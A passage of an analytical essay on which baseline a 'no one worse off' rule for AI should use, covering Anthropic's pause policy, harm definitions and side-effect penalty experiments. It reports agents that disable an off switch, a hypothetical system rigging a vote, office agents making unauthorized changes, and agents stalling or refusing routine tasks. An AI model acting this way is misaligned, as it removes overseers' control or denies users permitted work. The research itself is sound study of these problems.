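But comparison with a careless rival perversely allows the developer to do more harm the more reckless the rival is, because a more reckless rival lowers everyone's baseline. Two developers can also both make this comparison. Suppose a resident is at 10 if neither deploys and at 6 if one or both do. Each developer can say that she would be at 6 anyway because of the other. She has lost 4 points, even though neither developer has left her below the baseline it used.

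### The 2026 arguments about pausing

Anthropic's safety policy used to avoid this comparison. The summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures keeping the risks "below acceptable levels". As worded, that standard is absolute and doesn't depend on what other companies would do, although Anthropic was always free to revise the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old commitment as one to pause.

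The rewrite of February 2026 dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives a fuller explanation. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. On this view, the total risk from all developers is what should count, so the company compares continuing with a world in which it alone stops.

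An appendix makes the comparison depend on the state of the race. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay for as long as it needs to make that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every relevant competitor can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary until it can. In other cases it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

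Anthropic in effect holds itself to something close to the "nobody builds one" baseline when abstaining would produce that world, and to a lower baseline when it wouldn't. This is coherent, but it means that the protection people get from Anthropic's strictest commitment depends on Anthropic's own estimate of its lead. The policy also isn't a Pareto constraint, because its stated aim is that the models' benefits to the world exceed their costs, which allows some people to end up worse off.

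Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used two of these baselines in one sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Not building AI, he wrote, "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Humanity loses the benefits if nobody builds AI, while authoritarian powers end up with it if they build it and everyone else abstains. The two baselines support different conclusions, because the fear of authoritarian powers is an argument against pausing alone but not against a pause that everybody joins.

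In that essay, published in September, he asked for something short of a pause. The companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He insisted that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

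In his follow-up essay at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons, which again apply to different worlds. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi read the first reason as an objection to an American pause that China doesn't join. He wanted Amodei to say whether he thinks an indefinite pause would be desirable "if and only if it included all relevant parties", and if not, to rest his case on the other two reasons. I think thezvi is right to press him on this.

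Amodei's second essay also contains the comparison behind Anthropic's existence. He claims that a company that builds carefully can leave the world in less danger from AI than it would face without that company. This baseline goes further back than a decision not to deploy, because if the company had never existed, its rivals would have learned different things, hired different people and moved at a different speed. Amodei argues that Anthropic's safety practices spread to competitors, partly because recruits tell the firms they turn down why they chose Anthropic. thezvi grants some of that but adds that Anthropic's speed also induces others to race. So a world without Anthropic may have weaker safety practices and a slower race, and whether people are better off with Anthropic depends on which effect is larger.

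Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, announced on the day of the second essay, bears on how much one company's restraint changes. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no specific incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

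The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the effect much lower. In his group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two or three days later, because the company's research continues during the delay. He thinks the model somewhat understates the effect. If it is even roughly right, the world is almost the same whether or not one company delays a training run, so going ahead on time harms hardly anybody relative to a baseline in which the company delays. A rule that every company follows would have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a new model to improve its successors would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

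Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether to take it as given that rivals will go on developing AI. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Anthropic itself had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing, which Scientific American reported would need the leading labs to take part.

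If such a deal came about, the world without any one developer's system would no longer contain a careless rival. The baseline would move from the last row of the table to the row above it, and a deployment that harmed nobody by the old baseline would harm two people by the new one. A developer that uses the race as its baseline therefore stands to lose if the race ends, and it helps decide whether that happens.

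### A formal version, and one value per person

Marklund and colleagues, whose definition of harm compares an agent with a world that lacks it, put this comparison into mathematics. They model the world as a set of states, with a table of probabilities, called a transition matrix, for moving from one state to the next. Usually there is one matrix for each action the agent can take. Marklund and colleagues add another, $P_\emptyset$, for how the world moves when nobody deploys the agent. Starting from the state of the world when the agent becomes available, this matrix generates a random future $H^\emptyset$. The baseline value is the value of that future, on average:

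$$V^\emptyset = \mathbb{E}\left[r^*_\gamma(H^\emptyset)\right], \qquad r^*_\gamma(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^*(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r^*(s)$ is how good the designer finds state $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later states count for less. An agent whose expected value falls below $V^\emptyset$ is detrimental, because the designer would have done better not to deploy it.

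A detrimental agent need not be catastrophic, as the broken vase showed. They call their second reference point, the value of a future unrelated to human wants, the orthogonal value $V^\perp$. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \le V^\emptyset - \eta\,(V^\emptyset - V^\perp)$$

so $\eta$ is the share of the distance between the two reference values that the agent has destroyed.

One toy example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares with one especially good place and one especially bad one. People have already brought the world close to the good place, and they keep moving it closer. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. Of that 7.8, 4.1 comes from the world already being in a good state and 3.7 from the improvements people would still make.

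An agent that scored 7.7 would therefore be detrimental, losing about 1% of the distance. An agent that froze the world would score 4.1. It would pass against a fixed snapshot, because the world would never get worse than it was on the starting date. But it would lose 47% of the distance against the no-agent baseline, because the world would have improved without it.

The formalism doesn't specify which of the three worlds $P_\emptyset$ describes. Other companies' systems are part of the environment, so a designer could include them in $P_\emptyset$ or leave them out. In the toy world, people steadily improve things when there is no agent. If $P_\emptyset$ instead describes a reckless race that is likely to end badly, $V^\emptyset$ drops toward $V^\perp$, and an agent can cause a catastrophe, as defined, with a loss that is small in absolute terms. If $V^\emptyset$ drops below $V^\perp$,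 the definition stops making sense, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge for cases they regard as contrived.

Their model also has a single designer, whose preferences $r^*$ stand for what is good. A Pareto constraint needs one value per person. The natural extension gives everyone their own $r_i$ and requires

$$V_i^{\text{agent}} \ge V_i^\emptyset \text{ for every person } i$$

The future $H^\emptyset$ is the same for everyone, but each person values it differently. An agent can therefore be beneficial for its designer and detrimental for the designer's neighbour, so we can't decide whether to deploy it from a single number.

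The measure of catastrophe can also be applied to each person. The ratio $(V_i^\emptyset - V_i)/(V_i^\emptyset - V_i^\perp)$ stays the same if someone's utility scale changes its zero or its unit, so it avoids the Celsius and Fahrenheit problem. But saying that someone who loses 40% of the distance from $V_i^\emptyset$ to $V_i^\perp$ has suffered more than someone who loses 10% requires a comparison between people, which the Pareto constraint was supposed to make unnecessary. The unit is also not obviously fair, because a minor setback registers as a near-total catastrophe for a person who finds the present world only slightly better than a random one.

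For some people the distance may even be negative. The definition assumes that past human activity made the world better by the designer's standards, which is plausible when the designer's own activity shaped that world. But a prisoner or a member of a persecuted minority might prefer a world arranged at random.

### Choosing a default in definitions of harm

Researchers who try to define harm for AI systems also need something like a baseline, which they usually call the default. *Counterfactual Harm*, a 2022 paper by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, begins with a medical example. Half the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom die. Another drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive.

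Most doctors would prefer the drug that never kills anybody, and average survival can't explain why. Richens and his co-authors compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened to that same patient under a default action, here no treatment. They count harm as the expected shortfall:

$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\; U(\text{outcome under the default}) - U(\text{actual outcome})\}\right]$$

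The drug that does nothing when it fails harms nobody, and it saves 30% of patients who would otherwise have died. The other drug saves 40% who would have died, but it kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have lived without it, so 10% of patients die because of the drug. The net gain is 30% for both drugs, but a decision-maker who gives harm extra weight will choose the harmless one.

This matters for a Pareto constraint because "nobody worse off than without the AI" can be applied before or after the outcomes are known. Before treatment, the drug that sometimes kills raises every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%, so it makes nobody worse off in expectation. Afterwards, one patient in ten is dead who would have been alive without it. A rule based on actual outcomes would forbid the drug, along with practically anything else done to millions of people, since somebody always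 has bad luck. If the rule is based on expected outcomes instead, it permits the drug, and those deaths don't violate it.

Whether the doctor harms anyone also depends on the choice of default. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who leaves the patients untreated harms nobody, by definition. If the default is the harmless drug, because any competent hospital would have given it, the same doctor harms the 30% of patients who would have lived with the drug. The patients' outcomes are the same in both cases.

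In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, published the same year, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern use a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it rather than some alternative caused them a worse outcome. Their account of causation is also more refined than "it wouldn't have happened otherwise", so it can handle cases where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome if the first had not.

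The translator in the table ends up at 5 when the developer deploys its system. The rival, beaten to the market, never deploys. If the developer had abstained, the rival would have deployed and she would still have ended up at 5, so a simple comparison with the developer's abstention shows no harm. The refined account lets us hold fixed the fact that the rival stayed out. With the rival out, she would have been at 8 if the developer had abstained. So the developer caused her loss, and if the default level for her is above 5, the developer harmed her.

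That seems the better answer to "she would have lost it anyway". If a thief takes a bicycle five minutes before another thief would have, he has still stolen it. But the definition gives that answer only if somebody supplies a default level, and a developer who thinks people should expect to live in a race would set it at 5. The refinement removes the excuse that a developer's act is harmless because a rival was ready to do the same.

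### Losses the AI could have prevented

The no-AI baseline permits much more waiting. If a disease would have killed someone in a world without the AI, that person is no worse off when the AI's owners keep the cure to themselves, or when they delay building the AI for twenty years. Under this baseline, anyone may refuse to deploy for any reason, as long as rivals don't deploy either.

Around 60 million people die each year. If an AI could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would mean about half a million deaths it could have prevented. None of these people would be worse off than in a world without the AI. Amodei has a personal reason to mind such delays. In the September essay he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

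In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary ageing and death. The paper considers the interests of people alive now and sets more exotic considerations aside.

His simplest calculation goes like this. The average person has about 40 years left. If a superintelligence cured ageing, so that everybody's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy young adult, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If $p$ is the probability that the superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises the average person's expected lifespan as long as

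$$(1-p) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $p$ below about 97%. His fuller models allow for safety research that makes waiting worthwhile, for people caring less about the distant future, and for extra years being worth less as they accumulate. They still often favour accepting a high risk. For many settings the best plan is to get to the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

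Bostrom weighs interests, whereas a Pareto constraint would require the gamble to be good for every person. This changes the limit on $p$ only a little. A newborn with 80 years ahead still gains expected years for any $p$ below about 94%. So if people cared only about the expected length of their own lives, a rule against making anybody worse off than in a world without superintelligence would permit launching one that had a 90% chance of killing them all. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, the newborn's limit would still be about 76%.

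People do care about other things, including their children and whether humanity goes on, and the constraint uses each person's own judgment. A single person who would rather keep 40 safe years than gamble them for a chance at 1,400 can therefore block the launch. But nobody can block waiting, not even a dying person who is optimistic about the launch, because waiting gives everyone exactly their baseline.

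That asymmetry has a respectable argument behind it. Most legal systems punish killing much more readily than failing to rescue, and a person who declines to take part in somebody else's gamble has done nothing to them. The argument is strongest when rescue is burdensome or uncertain. It is weaker when a system exists, works and could cure someone at almost no cost, and its owners just prefer not to use it.

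### People who exist in only one of the worlds

The comparison so far has assumed that each person exists both with and without the AI. This is true of people already alive when the two worlds diverge, but not of those born later. A child conceived at a slightly different time would be a different person, and an AI that changes where people work, whom they meet and how long they live will soon change who is conceived almost everywhere. After a century, there may be nobody alive in one world who would have existed in the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored this puzzle, which he called the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

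The constraint $u_i(x) \ge d_i$ can't be tested for someone who never exists in the no-AI world, because $d_i$ is person $i$'s value in that world, which such a person doesn't have.

The simplest fix is to protect only people who exist in both worlds. Then an AI could arrange for the people of 2150 to live in squalor without making any protected person worse off, so long as those alive today don't mind. The same restriction means that Bostrom's calculation counts human extinction only as the loss of the remaining years of people now alive, though he is open about limiting the question in this way.

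Another repair is to give nonexistence a value, say 0, and count a life below that as worse than nothing. This requires a zero point, which standard utility theory doesn't supply. If the value also applies to people who would exist only without the AI, then someone who would have lived at 7 but is never born because of the AI drops from 7 to 0. Practically any large action prevents some births and causes others, so practically any large action would fail to be a Pareto improvement.

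A designer could instead compare positions, requiring that the poorest tenth of people in 2150 live at least as well as the poorest tenth would have without the AI. I find this the most sensible of the repairs, but it gives up what made the rule attractive, because it compares the welfare of two different groups of people and no longer gives each individual a veto.

The model with a single designer avoids this difficulty because the designer exists in both futures and can have preferences about the people who live in them. Future people then matter as much as the designer cares about them.

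### Nobody is owed a share

Even if everybody agreed which world "without the AI" means, everybody existed in both worlds, and the AI were safe, this baseline would still allow a very unequal split. In Drexler's example, two parties each hold half of a total of 1, which then grows a thousandfold. If the growth comes from the AI, a no-AI baseline allows one party to take 999.5 and leave the other with its original 0.5, because the other party is no worse off than without the AI. If the comparison is with a world where a careless rival would have left the other party 0.1, that party could even lose most of what it had.

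This baseline assumes that people are entitled to the life they would have had without the AI, but to nothing that the AI makes possible. Whoever controls the AI may share the gains, and may have good reasons to, but the rule doesn't require it.

One can defend this baseline. The gains wouldn't exist without the people who built the system, and it is hard to see how others can have a claim on wealth they were never going to receive. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued similarly about property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his view, someone may take an unowned thing for themselves if this leaves others no worse off than if it had stayed open to everybody.

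G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, replied to Nozick that the comparison leaves out too many alternatives. Suppose two people each get 5 from a field they both use. The first fences it, organizes the work, keeps 14 and pays the second 6. The second is better off than with an open field. But the second might have fenced it first and kept the 14, or the two might have run it together and had 10 each. Comparing the result only with the open field doesn't explain why the person who fenced it first should get the larger share.

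The same objection applies to AI with some force. Several companies are within months of each other, so the first to arrive can hardly claim that nobody else would have produced the gains. The systems learn from text that billions of people wrote, and everybody bears any risk of catastrophe from a launch. A person at 0.5 who supplied some of the training data and bears some of the risk can reasonably ask why their share is measured from a world in which the AI was never built, rather than from one in which a public body built it and divided the proceeds.

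## What doing nothing means for a system already running

The no-AI counterfactual suits a developer deciding whether to deploy a system. Once the system is running, people come to rely on it, and comparing outcomes with a world that never had it becomes less useful for deciding what the system should do next. Suppose a hospital lets an AI order its drugs and no longer employs anyone who knows how to order them. If the AI stops, the patients are worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. The inaction baseline, which is what happens if a deployed system does nothing, is therefore a separate candidate.

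Researchers have tried out inaction baselines in software, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They wanted to prevent side effects, meaning damage that the designer forgot to forbid, like the broken vase in Shah and colleagues' experiments. The usual method is to subtract a penalty for changing the world from the agent's reward. Lindner and colleagues write it as

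$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified for the task, $b$ is the baseline state, and $d$ measures how far the world is from $b$. The agent loses $\lambda$ units of reward for each unit of deviation.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer penalizing irreversible changes to banning them. A ban would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. The same penalty should still make an agent walk around a vase rather than break it, since the detour takes only a few extra steps.

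### Sushi, a vase and a conveyor belt

The simplest baseline is the starting state, $b = s_0$, the fixed snapshot from earlier. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there by a route that knocks the dish off the belt or by another route of the same length.

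With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the behavior the designers wanted and 0 is the behavior they feared, so it left the dish alone most of the time. With a penalty measured from the starting state, it scored 0 because it took the dish away from the diner. Eating is irreversible, so the agent would have been penalized just for letting it happen. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

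That result used relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become, on average, for the agent to reach each possible state of the world. Attainable utility, which measures how well the agent could still pursue a range of goals, also led to interference. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, did not. Nobody can restore the starting state once the belt has moved on, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did and had no effect on its choices.

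Using inaction from the start as the baseline avoids interference. This baseline is $b = s_t^{(0)}$, the state the world would have reached by time $t$ if the agent had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for letting the diner eat, and it scored close to 1.

But this baseline failed another test, in which a vase travels along the belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent took the vase off, collected the points and then put the vase back to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The vase would have broken without the agent's actions, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Suppose the vase would have broken after step 4 and the agent loses 2 points for each step of deviation. An agent that keeps the vase safe loses 32 points over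 the remaining 16 steps and ends with 18. If it puts the vase back at once, it loses only 6 points over three steps and ends with 44.

Inaction from the previous step was meant to fix this. The baseline, $b = s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing. An agent that has just lifted the vase is penalized for that change once, when it earns the reward. At the next step, the vase is off the belt in the baseline as well, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

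| Penalty measured from | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 (takes the dish away) | performs well |
| Inaction from the start | close to 1 | 0 (puts the vase back) |
| Inaction from the previous step | close to 1 | performs well |

The table gives results for the version of relative reachability that also counts changes the agent can reverse, though slowly. When Krakovna and colleagues ignored reversible changes and counted only reductions in reachability, the agent no longer put the vase back, because lifting a vase is not penalized if the agent could always return it.

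Restarting the comparison at every step creates a new problem, because it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so the agent is never penalized. Comparing two forecasts instead of two states fixes this. The program simulates what happens if the agent acts now and then does nothing, and what happens if it does nothing from now on, and bases the penalty on the difference.

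These are the clearest experiments on the choice of baseline, but they were easy in two ways. For each penalty, the team tried eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that best satisfied the designers' true preferences, which designers usually can't write down. The program also had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

### Bigger grids and a trapped child

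In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tried the starting-state baseline in an environment that can change without the agent acting. It is based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead and is updated at every step according to how many living neighbors it has. The agent earns points by building or removing patterns, and can easily wreck nearby patterns that earn it nothing. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new living squares at random.

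Agents trained without a penalty for side effects became good at the task but did a lot of damage. Their side effects fell 30–50% early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their goals, but they became no safer as their skill improved further. Wainwright and Eckersley then penalized the agent for every square that differed from its starting value. A moderate penalty gave the best compromise, though the damage was still considerable. With larger penalties, the agents tended to do nothing and never finished their tasks.

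On levels with spawners, the penalty backfired. New life kept appearing, so the agents soon accumulated large penalties for changes they hadn't made, and they preferred destroying a spawner to letting it keep producing. This repeats the sushi result in a world with hundreds of moving parts. Wainwright and Eckersley didn't train agents against an inaction baseline, because that would have required giving the agents a full simulation of the world. They did use an inaction baseline to grade the agents afterwards, comparing 1,000 states sampled after the agent's run with 1,000 from a run in which it never acted.

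A different weakness of inaction baselines is that they don't count a failure to help. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a small grid world based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 for every step. It could smash vats, and in some versions a person was trapped in one.

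In one of these versions, the occupied vat stood on the shortest route to the goal. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal smashed the vat and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With a penalty measured against inaction from the previous step, the vat survived in 99.7% of episodes and the agent freed the person in 0.3%. Inaction would also have left the person in the vat, so the agent received no penalty for leaving them there.

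When the vat stood to the side, the agent left the person trapped in it, with or without the penalty. Rescues rose to 99.8% in both versions only when Tong and colleagues added a reward for improving the trapped person's prospects over what they would be if the agent did nothing. The agent estimated those prospects from its own experience of getting stuck in vats. That works when the person's situation resembles the agent's own, but it would be much less reliable for grief or a lost job.

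### Taking your hands off the wheel

The conveyor-belt tests assume that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Moving the baseline back to the start of the journey doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was already moving.

An unsafe baseline favors a bad action and can also let the agent cause harm without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a car on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment would put the car in a ditch. If letting go is the baseline, the agent isn't penalized for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

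Forecasting has a similar problem, because if the forecast assumes that the agent does nothing after its next action, any action that needs a follow-up looks disastrous. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an agent considering a jump can't plan the landing. They suggest forecasting with the agent's actual plan instead. The baseline itself could also be a fallback that experts consider safe, such as having a car follow the road, but somebody has to design one for every task. Lindner and colleagues regard this as an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

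Undoing an effect is sometimes right. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from Krakovna's later work, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. If the baseline is inaction from the previous step, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the forecast assumes it will do nothing more. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the robot has a reason to close the door, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

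Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by their causal relation to the task. The open door is a means to the shopping, so the robot should close it afterward. The intact vase is a consequence of completing the task, and presumably the reason somebody wanted the task done. A program with a causal diagram could leave alone everything that follows from the goal and undo its other effects. This works for tasks that end in a definite goal. Nobody has extended it to open-ended tasks, like running a hospital pharmacy, where reward accumulates and the task is never complete.

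Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, propose a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a short period and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would close the door behind it when leaving, but it would have no reason to reverse last year's work. They limit the period because people make decisions that rely on earlier changes. If an AI drained a marsh twenty years ago and families have since built houses there, restoring the marsh would bring the world closer to how it would have been without the AI's actions, but it would flood those houses.

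### Why better prediction can lead to doing nothing

Most of the world is far more sensitive to small disturbances than a conveyor belt is. Naiff and Goel point out that even lifting a finger can change the weather slightly and so affect which children are born. If an agent measures its impact by the difference between two exact futures, practically every action will count as having an enormous impact.

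According to Lindner and colleagues, the agent does nothing if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is large enough to matter. If the designer lowers $\lambda$ until the agent acts, they add, the penalty may be too weak to deter real damage, because the measure doesn't distinguish a changed cloud from a hurricane. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction. An agent that predicts poorly isn't deterred, because it doesn't foresee that its delivery truck will alter next month's weather. Keeping the agent ignorant would be a poor solution, since it needs good predictions to avoid harm.

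One possible solution is to base the penalty on how much the agent's action changes the probability of each outcome. Most of these effects then cancel out. For example, nobody can predict today where rain will fall on a given day next spring, and the chance of rain is about the same whether or not the truck leaves. Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation of this when they wrote. SafeLife's grading method is related, since it compares a range of states instead of a single one.

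Another way is to choose which features of the world count. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal to track billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The features chosen must reflect what people care about. Otherwise, an AI might notice that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be a trivial change by comparison.

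### Dalrymple's penalty for leaving the expected path

Dalrymple's penalty is of the same kind. It applies to plans that push the world away from the path it would take if no powerful AI acted. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he explains that the easiest plan for an otherwise harmless task might involve seizing control of unrelated things. He would score the whole path and not just the end state, because otherwise a good end state might excuse harmful steps along the way.

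He acknowledges that if the system has a forecast of that path, it can reduce its penalty by forcing the world to follow the forecast. Suppose the forecast is that a town will vote to build a bridge, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. The system can eliminate that risk of divergence by rigging the vote.

His remedy is to make the system deeply uncertain about human decisions. It would consider a range of ways people might behave, without assigning them precise probabilities, and judge each plan by the worst case. The mathematics comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning with sets of probability distributions. One way to see how this could work is to compare what each possible town does with what it would have done if left alone.

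| Plan | Divergence if the town would have voted yes | Divergence if it would have voted no | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rig the vote for yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the vote alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving people alone now has the lowest worst-case penalty, but this protection applies only where the system is uncertain about what will happen. If the system can forecast a river's course precisely, it still has a reason to keep the river on that course.

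A commenter under the post asked how Dalrymple would define divergence, and how the system could avoid interfering with people and still achieve anything, given that every useful action has butterfly effects. Suppose the task is to supply a town with clean water. People will respond by moving there, opening businesses or quarreling over the land, and the system has deliberately vague beliefs about which of these they will do. In the worst case, their responses change the town beyond recognition, so the penalty may rule out supplying the water too. The designer could exempt whatever people freely do in response to the system, but that exemption would seem to cover what they do after hearing propaganda, which was the commenter's worry.

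Dalrymple's answer relies on other parts of his design. The superintelligent component would only produce a plan and a proof that the plan meets a specification people had already written with the help of weaker AI. It would never argue with people about what is good. He conceded that somebody could remove the uncertainty and insert a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language, and that the resulting plan would then probably try to persuade people, but he classed that as misuse. Another participant suggested that the system would have little need for propaganda if governments had already agreed to follow its plans, but admitted that this did not directly answer the question. Dalrymple agreed with another objection, that the mathematics was unfinished, and put the chance of the whole approach working in time at about 30%.

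### Lists of permitted actions

Current language-model agents, which handle email and calendars on a user's behalf, are easier to check because every change they make appears in a log. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes that the user's request authorizes for each of 201 office tasks and counts any other change as a violation, without using a baseline state. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a weekly series commits a violation if it cancels the whole series. If the user asks it to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and two emails match, the list is empty, because the agent should ask which one the user means.

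In the test, 11 models each attempted every task once and made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have since replaced several of the 11. Ambiguous requests caused much of the problem, with unauthorized changes in 38.8% of those runs even though the models were instructed to ask when in doubt. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorized change. This is a fairer measure of the side effects of success, because the scoring automatically counts the goal of an ambiguous task as achieved.

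No forecast is necessary, so the problems of butterfly effects and crashing cars don't arise. But somebody has to write the list, which is feasible for three office tools and much harder for a system that can do almost anything. The list also protects the user's wishes, and the user may authorize an email that ruins somebody else.

Office agents also fail by not acting. *ClawsBench* (2026), another test in simulated workspaces, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed "safety paralysis" in 6.8% of its runs in an agent framework called OpenClaw, deliberating over routine tasks without doing them. In the same framework, GPT-5.4 refused the task in 39 runs after reading a warning that authentication was disabled. In a different framework, it continued despite the same warning. A penalty measured against inaction would be zero for the paralyzed runs.

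### From changes in the world to losses for people

Choosing $b$ is also a problem for a Pareto constraint, but the constraint measures loss to each person, while these penalties measure change in the world or in what the agent can do.

In Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant, an AI whose penalty depends on the mass of waste may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. It also has no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost, since that is a change too. A Pareto constraint forbids the poison if it harms somebody, and allows the oxygen and the carbon dioxide removal. In the penalty formula, a big enough reward outweighs any damage, as with the eggs, whereas the constraint rules out any action that leaves even one person worse off.

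Measuring what the agent can do also leaves a loophole that Naiff and Goel describe. An agent penalized for gaining power can build a second system that it doesn't control, because that system's powers don't count as its own. Counting losses to people closes this loophole, at least for harm that the second system does, but it lets an AI gain any amount of power as long as nobody ends up worse off. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in an environment with an off switch. Agents penalized only for reductions in what they could do, measured against inaction, disabled the switch. Agents also penalized for increases left it alone. A Pareto constraint counts only reductions, so it would protect an off switch only if losing the switch made somebody worse off.

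The failures in the experiments change form when the rule counts losses. The diner gains from eating the sushi, so a Pareto constraint measured from the starting state gives the AI no reason to take the sushi away. The constraint would still require the AI to make up for losses it didn't cause, like the translator's.

Likewise, the AI has no reason to put the vase back on the belt, because the vase's owner is better off with it intact. Worse, inaction from the start lets the AI take back benefits it has provided. Suppose a patient would be at 2 if the AI had never acted, and its treatment has brought her to 9. Her baseline is still 2, so the AI may later do anything to her that leaves her at 2 or above. If the baseline is inaction from the previous step, the AI may not leave her below 9, because she would stay at 9 if it did nothing more.

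The person in the vat does badly under either version. Doing nothing leaves them where they are, so the rule permits it. Smashing the vat may even break the rule, because the vat's owner would have kept it if the AI had done nothing. The AI would have to compensate the owner first, unless the owner didn't mind.

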